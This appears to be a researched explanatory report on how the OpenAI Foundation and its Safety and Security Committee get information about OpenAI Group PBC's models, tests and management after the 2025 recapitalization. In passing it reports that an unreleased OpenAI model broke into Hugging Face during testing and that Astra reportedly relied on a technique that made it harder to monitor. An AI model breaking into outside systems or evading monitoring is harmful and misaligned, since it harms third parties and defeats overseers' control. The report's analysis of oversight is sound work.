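# Information rights of the OpenAI Foundation under the October 2025 recapitalization

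## The Foundation, the company and the documents that bind them

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT. The arrangement dates from 28 October 2025, when a restructuring known as the recapitalization turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation has shareholders and seeks profit, but its directors must also pursue a public purpose named in its founding document. The Foundation chooses the company's directors, and a committee of the Foundation's board can stop the company from releasing a model.

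The Foundation's information rights are its legal means of finding out what the company is doing, including which models it is training, how they performed in safety tests, and how managers are running the company. Some of these rights are in agreements that OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, some are in unpublished contracts between the Foundation and the company, and some are in Delaware's general corporation law.

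### Two organizations with one mission

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger-scale research. According to OpenAI's web page *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the Foundation and the subsidiary is now the company. Both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work better than people) benefits all of humanity. In the legal documents, the Foundation is "the NFP" and the company is "the PBC".

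On 27 October 2025 OpenAI concluded a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), Rob Bonta. Paragraph 3 of this California memorandum commits the Foundation and the company to the same mission. On most questions, the company's directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' financial interests, but paragraph 8 describes a clause in the company's founding document that requires them to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

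It is hard to tell how far that clause reaches because OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security". Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, noted that the company's articles leave the phrase undefined. Two months later, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates that campaigned against the restructuring, reported that OpenAI had still not explained how it interprets the phrase. The missing definition matters for access to information as well as for decisions, because some of the Foundation's rights cover only material related to safety and security.

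The wording of the mission is also in dispute. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the structure's first year, accuses OpenAI of quietly dropping references to safety from the nonprofit's mission statement during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since. Both may be right, and the binding text may be unaffected, because paragraph 3 preserves the mission as the Foundation's certificate of incorporation stated it at the time, whatever shorter version OpenAI uses elsewhere.

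The Foundation and the company have separate boards with mostly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card* counts eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board that oversees safety practices across both organizations and has authority to halt a release.

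### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 structure

OpenAI's first plan would have ended nonprofit control. In December 2024 it announced that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) observed that the nonprofit would have kept only the powers of a minority shareholder. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the conversion broke, and had retained independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis to examine it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. This followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings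 completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In a letter that month Not For Private Gain objected that directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation would owe no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate of incorporation imposed one. The October settlement met that objection only for safety and security. Bonta's memorandum is dated 27 October. The next day Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection (the Delaware statement) and OpenAI completed the recapitalization.

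The change of plan made a large difference to the Foundation's access to information. A minority shareholder in a private company usually gets the information its investment contract provides and the records a court will let it inspect. Under the 2025 structure, the Foundation also has a safety committee with authority over the company, a seat in the boardroom for that committee's chair, and a claim on the company's staff and models.

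### Ownership and control

The Foundation's financial interest in the company comes from its ordinary shares. It also holds all of the company's Class N stock, which carries the power to choose its directors.

OpenAI reported that the Foundation held 26% of the ordinary shares at closing, worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company ($130 billion ÷ 0.26). The Foundation took control of the new company that day, although Microsoft was a larger shareholder, with roughly 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

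In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, a figure that includes the new money. Subtracting the $122 billion leaves $730 billion as the value of the shares that existed before. If every share sold in the round was newly issued, the old shares made up 730/852 of the company afterwards, or 85.7%, and the Foundation's part of them came to:

26% × 85.7% ≈ 22.3% of the company

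22.3% × $852 billion ≈ $190 billion

The Foundation's percentage fell by almost four points while the value of its stake rose by about $60 billion, because investors paid a higher price per share than the closing valuation implied. The 22.3% is an estimate. The actual percentage would be higher if some of the money bought existing shares, and lower if the company had issued other new shares since October, for instance to employees. The estimate is reasonably consistent with the "close to $200 billion" that Not For Private Gain gave in September 2026.

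A tax filing that The New York Times obtained in December 2026 gives a figure for an earlier date. The newspaper's report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), put the Foundation's equity at about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, plus rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. The 26% excludes those rights, which are probably the warrant that OpenAI has described. It entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed over caution, and that this could influence the SSC's judgments about releasing models.

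Under paragraph 2 of the California memorandum, the Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and a power to remove them, for as long as it holds Class N stock. The condition does not mention its percentage of the ordinary shares. Aguilar and Bracy concluded that the Foundation could sell its entire financial stake and still control the board. They describe Class N as a single share. That would explain why the company may issue 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, a figure that Logan Donovan of the incorporation agent Harvard Business Services recorded in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The final share in that total is probably Class N.

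The stock also gives the Foundation vetoes under paragraph 7, which requires its prior written approval for the company to change its stated mission or its Corporate Governance Guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, create most other kinds of stock with voting rights on directors, or amend its certificate or bylaws in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the stock.

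Dilution could weaken the Foundation's control in one respect. Other shareholders can remove a limited number of directors by a two-thirds vote, and the Foundation's ordinary shares help it block a removal. Otherwise, its formal authority would stay the same even if its economic stake shrank to almost nothing.

Whether that authority serves the mission depends on the people who hold it. Not For Private Gain pointed out that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal first to the company, Class N would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers during Elon Musk's unsolicited bid for it. These powers can protect a charity's mission or a sitting board, and an outsider cannot tell from the certificate alone which they are protecting.

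### Why a controller needs information

Class N gives the Foundation powers over the company but does not, by itself, oblige anyone to tell the Foundation when it may need to use them. The Foundation needs to know how a director has behaved to decide whether to replace them. To decide whether to halt a model, the SSC must know that the model exists, what the tests found and when the company plans to release it.

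A veto over a merger automatically brings the Foundation some information, because the company has to ask for approval and the Foundation can refuse to answer until it has seen the terms. The SSC's power to halt a release does not, because the release goes ahead if the committee hears nothing. The SSC's power would work more like the merger veto if the company had to submit each safety decision for approval. The California memorandum provides for the committee to have "an effective approval right", but the contract that defines the right is unpublished.

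OpenAI has already had one crisis over what its board knew. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that on 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. In the announcement, which Fan and Nguyen quote in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, the board added that the lack of candor was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

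What happened between Altman and the board remains contested, so the board's complaint should not be treated as proven. Stokel-Walker notes that a later independent review attributed the episode to a breakdown in trust. But the complaint came from a body with more formal power than the Foundation has now. The old nonprofit had what Not For Private Gain calls management-level control over the business. Altman, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, also held three of the six board seats, yet the other directors still did not feel informed.

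The Foundation now also has little capacity to find things out by itself. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, which in September found no public evidence of staff assigned to oversee the company. The directors on the SSC serve part-time. The Foundation therefore relies heavily on the company to send it information, which makes it dependent on what the company has promised to send.

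### The documents and their status

Seven documents set out most of those promises. The table below ranks them roughly by legal force.

| Document | What it does | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's certificate of incorporation, filed 28 October 2025 | Creates Class N stock, states the mission and makes it the sole consideration on safety and security | Yes |
| California memorandum, 27 October 2025 | Records OpenAI's commitments to California, including the SSC chair's access to board papers | Yes |
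| Delaware statement, 28 October 2025 | Records largely parallel commitments to Delaware | Yes |
| SSC approval contract between the Foundation and the company | Is to give the SSC an effective approval right over safety and security actions | No, but OpenAI must give California a copy |
| Support and Services Agreement between the same two parties | Obliges the company to provide reasonable access to staff, models, research and other resources without charge | No |
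| Written consent of the Foundation's board, 15 September 2024 | Sets out the SSC's authority | No, apart from a passage quoted in the California memorandum |
| The company's Corporate Governance Guidelines | Set rules for how the company's board works; changes need the Foundation's approval | No published text known |

The certificate comes first because it is the company's constitution. Under Delaware law it overrides the bylaws and any policy the board adopts, and it binds directors and shareholders whether or not they signed anything. Below it the ranking is looser, since the documents bind different people. The California memorandum is an agreement between Bonta and the Foundation, signed for the Foundation by OpenAI's deputy general counsel. The company is not named as a party in its own right. That is one reason the two contracts matter so much: through them the company owes its duties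 directly to the Foundation, and not only by way of what the Foundation has promised a state official. (How far anyone can enforce either kind of promise is a separate question.)

The written consent ranks lower still, because it is a resolution in which the Foundation's board gave powers to its own committee, and a board can normally rewrite its own resolutions. However, paragraph 11 of the memorandum requires the Foundation to give California advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. The Governance Guidelines are company policy, and the Class N veto protects them from amendment.

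The Delaware statement includes information clauses. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, the SSC's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything regularly shared with directors, plus any further material on safety and security. The Foundation also gets access to the company's research, models and employees. Not For Private Gain locates these commitments in paragraphs 8 and 11 of the statement, which match paragraphs 10 and 13 of the California document.

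The certificate appears to contain no information clause. The California memorandum and Not For Private Gain describe its provisions on the mission (Article III), the Class N approvals (Article IV) and the removal of directors (Article V), and the memorandum mentions no information clause in it. The memorandum lists the chair's right to papers among OpenAI's commitments to the state, and describes access to staff and models as part of the Support and Services Agreement.

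If that is the whole picture, the Foundation's control and its access to information have different legal bases. The power to appoint directors is in the company's constitution, where a change would need the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to California. The details of what the Foundation may see are mostly in private contracts, which the two parties can ordinarily amend by agreement, and nine people sit on both sides. There is some protection, since OpenAI must promptly send California any material amendment to the SSC approval contract, and the company cannot end the Support and Services Agreement without the Foundation's written consent. Still, Not For Private Gain thought it uncertain enough whether the SSC's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing to ask OpenAI to confirm that they would. It also noted that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the approval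 right, including whether it remains in place.

An eighth document, the company's bylaws, has become public only in part, through the *Musk v. Altman* trial. The October 2025 bylaws require a vote of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an account of the court papers by the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do so. If the Foundation learned something damaging about the chief executive, it would therefore have to persuade the company's directors to act, or replace enough of them.

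More of these documents may become public soon. By July 2026, OpenAI had filed its first paperwork for a stock market listing, and US securities rules require a company going public to file its certificate of incorporation, bylaws and material contracts. Contracts with a controlling shareholder would very likely be considered material.

For now, the public documents and Delaware law point to five channels through which the Foundation can learn about the company:

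- **SSC oversight.** The committee reviews how the company develops and deploys models, and can ask for information before it lets a release proceed.
- **Observer seats.** The SSC's chair attends the company's board and committee meetings without a vote and receives the papers. OpenAI has said that a second Foundation director will also observe the board.
- **Access to resources.** The Foundation can call on the company's employees, models and research where it reasonably needs them for its mission.
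- **Shared directors and approval powers.** Nine directors learn about the company by serving on its board, and the company must come to the Foundation for consent to certain major changes.
- **Inspection by law.** Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders and directors demand to see a company's books and records, and go to court if it refuses.

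## What the safety committee can learn about models and evaluations

The Foundation's most specific powers over the company's models belong to the SSC, and paragraphs 9 and 11 of the California memorandum describe them. Paragraph 9 has the committee oversee safety practices and approve safety-related actions, and paragraph 11 lets it demand changes to a model or stop its release. Neither paragraph entitles the committee to receive test results or any other document. Its claim to them is implied, because it can withhold approval until it sees the evidence. For anything more explicit, it has to rely on OpenAI's own policy statements and perhaps on the unpublished SSC approval contract.

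### Paragraph 9: oversight and approval

Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI preserves the authorities that the written consent of 15 September 2024 gave the SSC. It quotes one of them: "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and its controlled affiliates "with respect to model development and deployment".

The word "including" comes before the quotation, so the consent probably contains other authorities that are not public. The quoted authority covers development as well as deployment, so it should extend to training runs. But the committee reviews "processes and practices", and the company could argue that a general account of how it tests models is enough, without the results for any particular model. That would be a poor reading, since it is hard to judge a testing process without looking at some tests,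 but the quoted words do not exclude it.

The consent also predates the company. The company counts as a controlled affiliate today because the Foundation appoints its directors. If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock, the company might no longer be a controlled affiliate, and the committee might lose this part of its authority.

The second half of paragraph 9 promises a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security "as described above". The last phrase most naturally refers to the passage on development and deployment, so the right should cover decisions about training. "Effective" could mean that the company needs the committee's sign-off before it acts, or that the company may act unless the committee objects. A sign-off rule would bring the committee information in the same way as the Foundation's merger veto, whereas under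 an objection rule the committee would have to find out about an action before it could object.

The contract presumably settles this, along with which actions the company must submit, how long before the planned date, with which documents, and whether silence counts as approval. If approval became automatic after a few days without a reply, the company could comply in full even if the committee hadn't read anything it submitted.

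### Paragraph 11: stopping a release

Paragraph 11 confirms that the SSC can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting the release of a model or AI system, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Those thresholds are the levels of dangerous capability at which the company's own policy requires stronger protections for a model. The committee could therefore stop the release of a model that stays below every threshold, or of one that crosses a threshold but has the required safeguards.

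The SSC could enforce the thresholds knowing only which side of each one a model fell on, but to overrule them sensibly it needs the underlying evidence, including the testers' doubts and the results that nearly crossed a threshold. Paragraph 11 is therefore probably the best textual argument that the SSC's implied right to information covers the test results themselves as well as management's conclusions.

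The paragraph is less helpful on training and internal use. The strongest measure it names is halting a release, and it does not mention stopping a training run or taking a model away from the company's own engineers. "Mitigation measures" may be broad enough to cover both, especially when read with paragraph 9's reference to development, but the company could dispute that reading.

### How far the implied right goes

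Other parts of the memorandum state information rights explicitly. Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair "will receive" what the company regularly shares with its board. Under paragraph 20, California's attorney general may "request and promptly receive" information material to reviewing certain proposed changes. Paragraphs 9 and 11 contain no equivalent for the committee as a whole. A court could treat the difference as deliberate, though it seems more likely that the drafters thought the right too obvious to write down, since the committee needs information to conduct its reviews. Even so, without explicit terms, the company decides, at least at first, what to send and when.

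The implied right works best when the company is waiting for the committee's answer. In *Musk v. Altman* testimony that Not For Private Gain quoted, Kolter said the committee's requests for more data before "final review" had sometimes delayed a model. The company had good reason to respond quickly, because it could not release the model until it did. It has less reason when it isn't waiting for the committee, such as after a release or during a training run that nobody submitted for approval.

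### OpenAI's promises of briefings and reports

OpenAI came closest to promising the committee specific information on 16 September 2024, the day after the date of the written consent. According to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases. The committee would also keep receiving regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and reports on monitoring after release. Representatives of the safety and security teams would meet with it regularly. The committee had already reviewed the safety criteria and evaluation results for o1, a reasoning model launched that month.

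Given the dates, this announcement is probably the best public guide to what the consent contains, but it creates no obvious legal duty. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the SSC's role more briefly in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. As in the announcement, the SSC oversaw major model releases and could delay one until the company had resolved safety concerns.

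An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), the company's policy for testing models for severe risks, explicitly allows the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to demand information. The SSC "will be given visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can "require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership as necessary" for the board's oversight role. The board may then reverse a decision or order a different course.

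This is useful to the committee, but limited in a few ways. The framework gives the committee visibility into processes and lets it require reports, but does not oblige leadership to send the results for a particular model unprompted. The 2024 promise of briefings partly fills that gap for major releases. The SSC also gets its reports from "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, and it reviews that same leadership's decisions. Finally, the framework gives the power to reverse a decision to "the Board", which was clear enough in April 2025, but there are now two boards. The term most naturally means the Foundation's board, because the SSC is its committee, but the text was written before the split.

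The company can also change the Preparedness Framework. An internal group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The procedure doesn't include approval by the SSC. In September 2024 OpenAI promised an integrated safety and security framework for model launches that the SSC would approve, which may or may not be the Preparedness Framework.

### Which version of the framework applies

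On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gave two causes: OpenAI had found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest danger level for hacking ability, and during testing an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

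The announced changes concerned technical safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* has sections on securing research environments, monitoring models' written reasoning and alignment research. None of these directly concerns who reports to the SSC. When OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* six weeks later, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 wording is the latest known statement of the committee's power to require reports.

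OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to satisfy California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. It expressly keeps the Preparedness Framework in use, and the two documents together describe the company's practice. Not For Private Gain pointed out that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow the framework it adopted under the state law, which for OpenAI is the newer document. The group considers that document narrower and weaker, in part because it applies largely to models that the company deploys externally. In the group's view, commitments found only in the Preparedness Framework have weaker legal backing than those California can enforce.

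### From test results to the committee

The Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. In each, a "High" level means the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a "Critical" level means it could create a new kind of threat. The table shows how a model moves through the review.

| Stage | What it produces | Who produces it | Who receives it |
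|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A Capabilities Report with the results of automated tests and observations that affect their interpretation | Company staff | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Capability finding | A judgment on whether the model has crossed a threshold, or a request for deeper tests | The Safety Advisory Group | Leadership |
| Safeguards | A Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and what risk remains | Company staff | The Safety Advisory Group |
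| Recommendation | Advice to release, to test the safeguards further or to change the conditions of release | The Safety Advisory Group | Leadership |
| Decision | A final choice to release or not, including acceptance of any remaining risk | The chief executive or a delegate | The SSC, through leadership's briefing on major releases |

The Safety Advisory Group is a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group. The framework expressly denies the group any power to "filibuster".

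The SSC does not receive the two reports directly at any stage of the published process. The framework does require the company to document the reports made to the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. An SSC member who knows the process could ask for these records by name, require both reports in full, and see roughly what the advisory group saw.

The public documents give no deadline for any of this. Kolter's reference to a final review implies that the committee usually looks at a model before release, as an approval right would require, but the documents do not establish how much time it gets.

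Astra illustrates the problem. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI published an early assessment that the model might reach the Critical level for hacking. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra did reach that level and that the safeguards were good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after publishing the early assessment.

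Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen test material during training, so it built a private version from 20 more recent flaws. Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that version too. In tests of the protections, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests from people using tricks to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defenses, such as automated filters, have to catch the remaining 8.5%. Paragraph 11 lets the SSC judge whether that is acceptable for a model with Critical abilities, regardless of what the thresholds permit.

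OpenAI's account of 1 September mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the SSC. Both may have seen everything, and a public summary need not list every internal approval. But the company was still running a new round of attacks on Astra's safeguards when it said it believed they were sufficient, and it released the model two days later. If the SSC had finished its review by 1 September, it did so without the full results of that round. Otherwise, refusing to approve the release would have meant contradicting the company in public.

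The committee also had no published standard to apply. The Preparedness Framework does not specify safeguards for Critical models. It requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI was improvising Astra's protections as the need arose. OpenAI could answer that it specified protections in its August and September statements and delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened them. Either way, unless an internal standard existed, the SSC had to judge the safeguards against an argument from the people who wanted to release the model, or work out its own standard.

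### Reliance on management's summaries

An accurate briefing can still leave out what the committee needs. For example, when the advisory group concludes that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it considers the risk that other developers' models already pose. Its conclusion could mean that Astra's protections are very strong, or that they are moderate and a rival's model with similar abilities is already available. The committee needs to know which is true if it wants to make its own decision.

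The people preparing the evidence also answer to leadership, and outsiders have had trouble identifying them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputed, saying the team remained. If the report was right, the committee may have lost an identifiable group of specialists to question.

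The committee can learn more than a thin summary contains. The September 2024 statement gives it regular contact with safety and security staff, who can mention things that a slide deck omits. Its members can also ask better questions than most directors could. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other three members that OpenAI named in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. None of those three was an AI safety researcher, so Paul Christiano's arrival in September 2026 probably made the committee's questions noticeably better. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government.

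Christiano's work as a federal adviser might have given the SSC a second source of information about models, but the Foundation's announcement appears to rule this out. In that role, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

Committee members need time as well as expertise. Not For Private Gain called it unrealistic in November 2025 to expect part-time directors to oversee thousands of employees by themselves, and asked for full-time staff and consulting experts for the committee. Reading two technical reports closely for each major release is substantial work, and releases are expected to become more frequent, according to the framework.

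### What counts as safety and security

The company decides what to bring to the SSC for approval, so it applies the undefined phrase "safety and security" first. If the company read the phrase narrowly, the SSC would not receive some proposals and would therefore have less information, even though no one had refused it a request.

The phrase plainly covers releasing a model with Critical hacking abilities, but other cases are less clear. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to reveal whether the SSC had reviewed the company's early 2026 contract with the Pentagon. The contract is a sale, but it also determines who uses the models and for what. The group also cited a report by The Information that Astra relied on a technique that made it cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. If the report is accurate, using the technique was an engineering decision that directly reduced safety, and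 management could have classified it either way.

Not For Private Gain noticed that paragraph 8 offers a partial definition. Its mission-only rule for safety and security issues extends to everything the SSC's members do as members of the committee. This settles how the committee must decide questions it has taken up, but gives little guidance on which questions the company must bring to it. The OpenAI Foundation now describes the SSC as governing safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". This description is broad about where the committee may look, but it doesn't clarify the disputed phrase.

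### Training, internal use and incidents

OpenAI now describes controls that start long before release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate sections on research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says the company contains models in isolated environments during research. The explicit promises to report to the SSC fit external deployment best, because the 2024 and 2025 statements both refer to major model releases and the strongest measure named in paragraph 11 is halting a release.

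There is some basis for a wider reading that includes unreleased models. The written consent covers development, and the 2024 statement promises reports on "future models". The Preparedness Framework applies to some AI agents used only internally and requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. So the company should be producing relevant reports before release, and the committee can require them. But the committee has to know there is something to ask about, and the promised briefings on major releases may come too late to alert it.

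OpenAI says it paused a large training run for future versions of Astra over safety and security concerns, then restarted it on 28 August 2026. On the broader reading of paragraph 9, the restart was a company action relating to safety and security in model development, so it needed the SSC's approval. On a narrower reading, the company would not need the committee's approval until it wanted to release the resulting model. OpenAI has not said publicly which reading it follows.

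The framework gives the SSC even less assurance of learning about incidents. If a risk of severe harm develops suddenly, the advisory group processes the report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. The passage describing this process gives the SSC no role. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework under a separate policy, and the company undertakes to investigate them, but it has no stated duty to tell the SSC. Reports on security assessments go to leadership.

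The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before there was a release to approve. OpenAI has said that the SSC would oversee the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier failures that led up to the break-in. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on 16 September 2026 that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. How much this could help the SSC depends on whether serious reports go beyond management.

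Two other changes should at least give the committee more to read. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and is mandatory for its most capable training runs. OpenAI has also argued that no frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should continue without structured safety documents. If the company adopts that rule, it will have a document at the training stage comparable to the reports it prepares before a release. Requiring the company to send that document to the SSC would help the committee oversee training more than the present wording of paragraphs 9 and 11 does.

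### A right measured by past practice

The approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". This standard probably seemed a sensible way to keep the restructuring from weakening the SSC, since the company cannot easily offer the committee less than it had before October 2025. It also meant the parties did not have to negotiate every detail in the memorandum.

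Almost nobody outside OpenAI knows what the practice was. The public has only the reference to the o1 review, the general statements of 2024 and 2025 and some courtroom testimony, which are compatible with quite different arrangements. The committee may have received full reports weeks ahead and voted on each major model, or leadership may have given a presentation shortly before launch and gone ahead if nobody objected. An approval right consistent with the first arrangement would give the committee a strong claim to information, but the second would support only a weak one. If the company and the committee ever disagreed about which arrangement had been the practice, most of the evidence would be in the company's files.

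Past practice may also be a poor standard for what the committee needs now. Before the recapitalization, OpenAI had no model that it rated Critical, so it cannot have had a practice of reviewing one. Informality was also less risky under the old structure, because the nonprofit's board could overrule managers even if a safety committee had no written right to approve their decisions. Overruling managers now depends more on the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

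California's attorney general, unlike the public, gets a copy of the contract. But if the contract only repeats the phrase about current practice, the attorney general will not learn much from it, and the memorandum does not separately require OpenAI to describe the practice.

### Requests to publish the written consent

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to immediately disclose any nonpublic documents on the scope of the SSC's responsibilities, including the consent of 15 September 2024. It also hoped that the attorneys general would require the committee to document its important decisions as it made them. In September 2026, it asked again for the consent, and also for the contract language that defines "safety and security", an account of when the committee had used its powers, and an explanation of how the company had kept the committee informed as incidents came to light.

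OpenAI has given no known public answer to either request. It may have reasons to keep parts of the approval contract private, for instance if an annex describes security procedures. The case for withholding the consent seems weaker, because it is a board resolution about a committee's powers, is more than two years old, and is unlikely to contain technical secrets. Publishing it would show what other authorities the SSC has, and whether they include an express right to receive reports. The contract would probably be more informative, because it should show what the company must bring to the committee and how early.

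## Observer seats and board papers

The SSC also has access to the papers that management prepares for the company's board. Paragraph 10 of the California Attorney General's memorandum makes the committee's chair a nonvoting board observer. Venture capital investors often negotiate this role when they want to follow a company closely without joining its board.

Paragraph 10 also requires the chair to be a Foundation director and not a company director. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI, and the chair, Zico Kolter, received its papers as a full member. When his colleagues joined the new company's board, he stayed off it. He therefore owes no loyalty to the company's shareholders and can judge its plans solely on the Foundation's behalf, but he lacks the information rights that Delaware law gives a company's directors and must rely on the wording of paragraph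 10 for access to information.

Fortune (2025) reported Kolter's view that the October agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. That seems fair for the power to halt a release, but less so for access to board papers, because he went from director to observer.

### Which papers the chair receives

The chair's right to attend covers "all PBC Board and committee meetings". The right to papers is narrower. It covers everything "regularly shared" with the company's board, plus any additional information shared with the board that relates to the safety and security of AI. The result depends on how often the board receives something and what it is about:

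| | Related to safety and security | On another subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared regularly** | Covered, such as a standing report on incidents | Covered, such as the quarterly accounts |
| **Shared once** | Covered, such as a memo on a break-in during testing | Not covered, such as a paper on a large computing contract |

Suppose management asks the board to approve a contract for several years of computing capacity, costing tens of billions of dollars. The paper discusses price, suppliers and delivery dates, so management treats it as a finance paper, and the board has not seen one like it before. Kolter has no clear right to a copy, although the contract could greatly affect safety. It helps determine how large a model the company can train, and it commits the company to payments that it may be able to meet only by releasing stronger models on schedule. Knowing about those payments would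 help the SSC understand why management wanted a quick answer on a release. The Foundation's vetoes would not necessarily bring the contract to the Foundation's attention either, because paragraph 7 covers sales of material assets but not purchases.

Kolter would have two reasonable arguments for seeing the paper. He could argue that "regularly shared" refers to how papers are delivered, so if management sends directors a pack before every meeting, everything in the pack counts, including a contract that appears in it only once. He could also argue that the contract is "related to" safety, because that test does not depend on how management labels it. But the company applies both tests first, and Kolter cannot dispute a decision to withhold a paper he does not know exists.

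His right to attend meetings narrows this gap, because he would hear the directors discuss the contract even if nobody had given him the paper, and could then ask for it. The right does not help if the board decides without meeting. Delaware law lets directors act by unanimous written consent, and OpenAI has used this procedure, including to set out the SSC's authority. Directors can also settle many matters in private calls, which are not meetings.

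The Delaware commitment may be slightly broader. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary refers to information shared with "PBC directors", while the California text refers to "the PBC Board". The difference could matter for committees such as the Audit & Risk Committee. If management sends a risk assessment only to that committee, some directors have received it, but arguably the board has not. Under the California wording, Kolter could then attend the committee's discussion without being entitled to the assessment. The California text also sets no deadline, so the company could send him a paper after the meeting where directors discussed it.

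### What management does not tell the board

Even if Kolter received every board paper, he would know only what management chose or was legally required to tell the directors. If a safety team found a serious flaw and management handled it without telling the board, neither the directors nor the observer would know about it.

The observer seat therefore protects the Foundation best against a company that informs its own board but not the Foundation. That is probably not the most likely failure, because nine Foundation directors sit on that board. A right to copies of board papers would not have fixed the lack of candor with the board that the nonprofit's directors alleged in 2023.

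### Employees' safety reports

California law requires the company to give its directors at least one kind of safety information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an AI transparency law, applies this duty to large frontier developers. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

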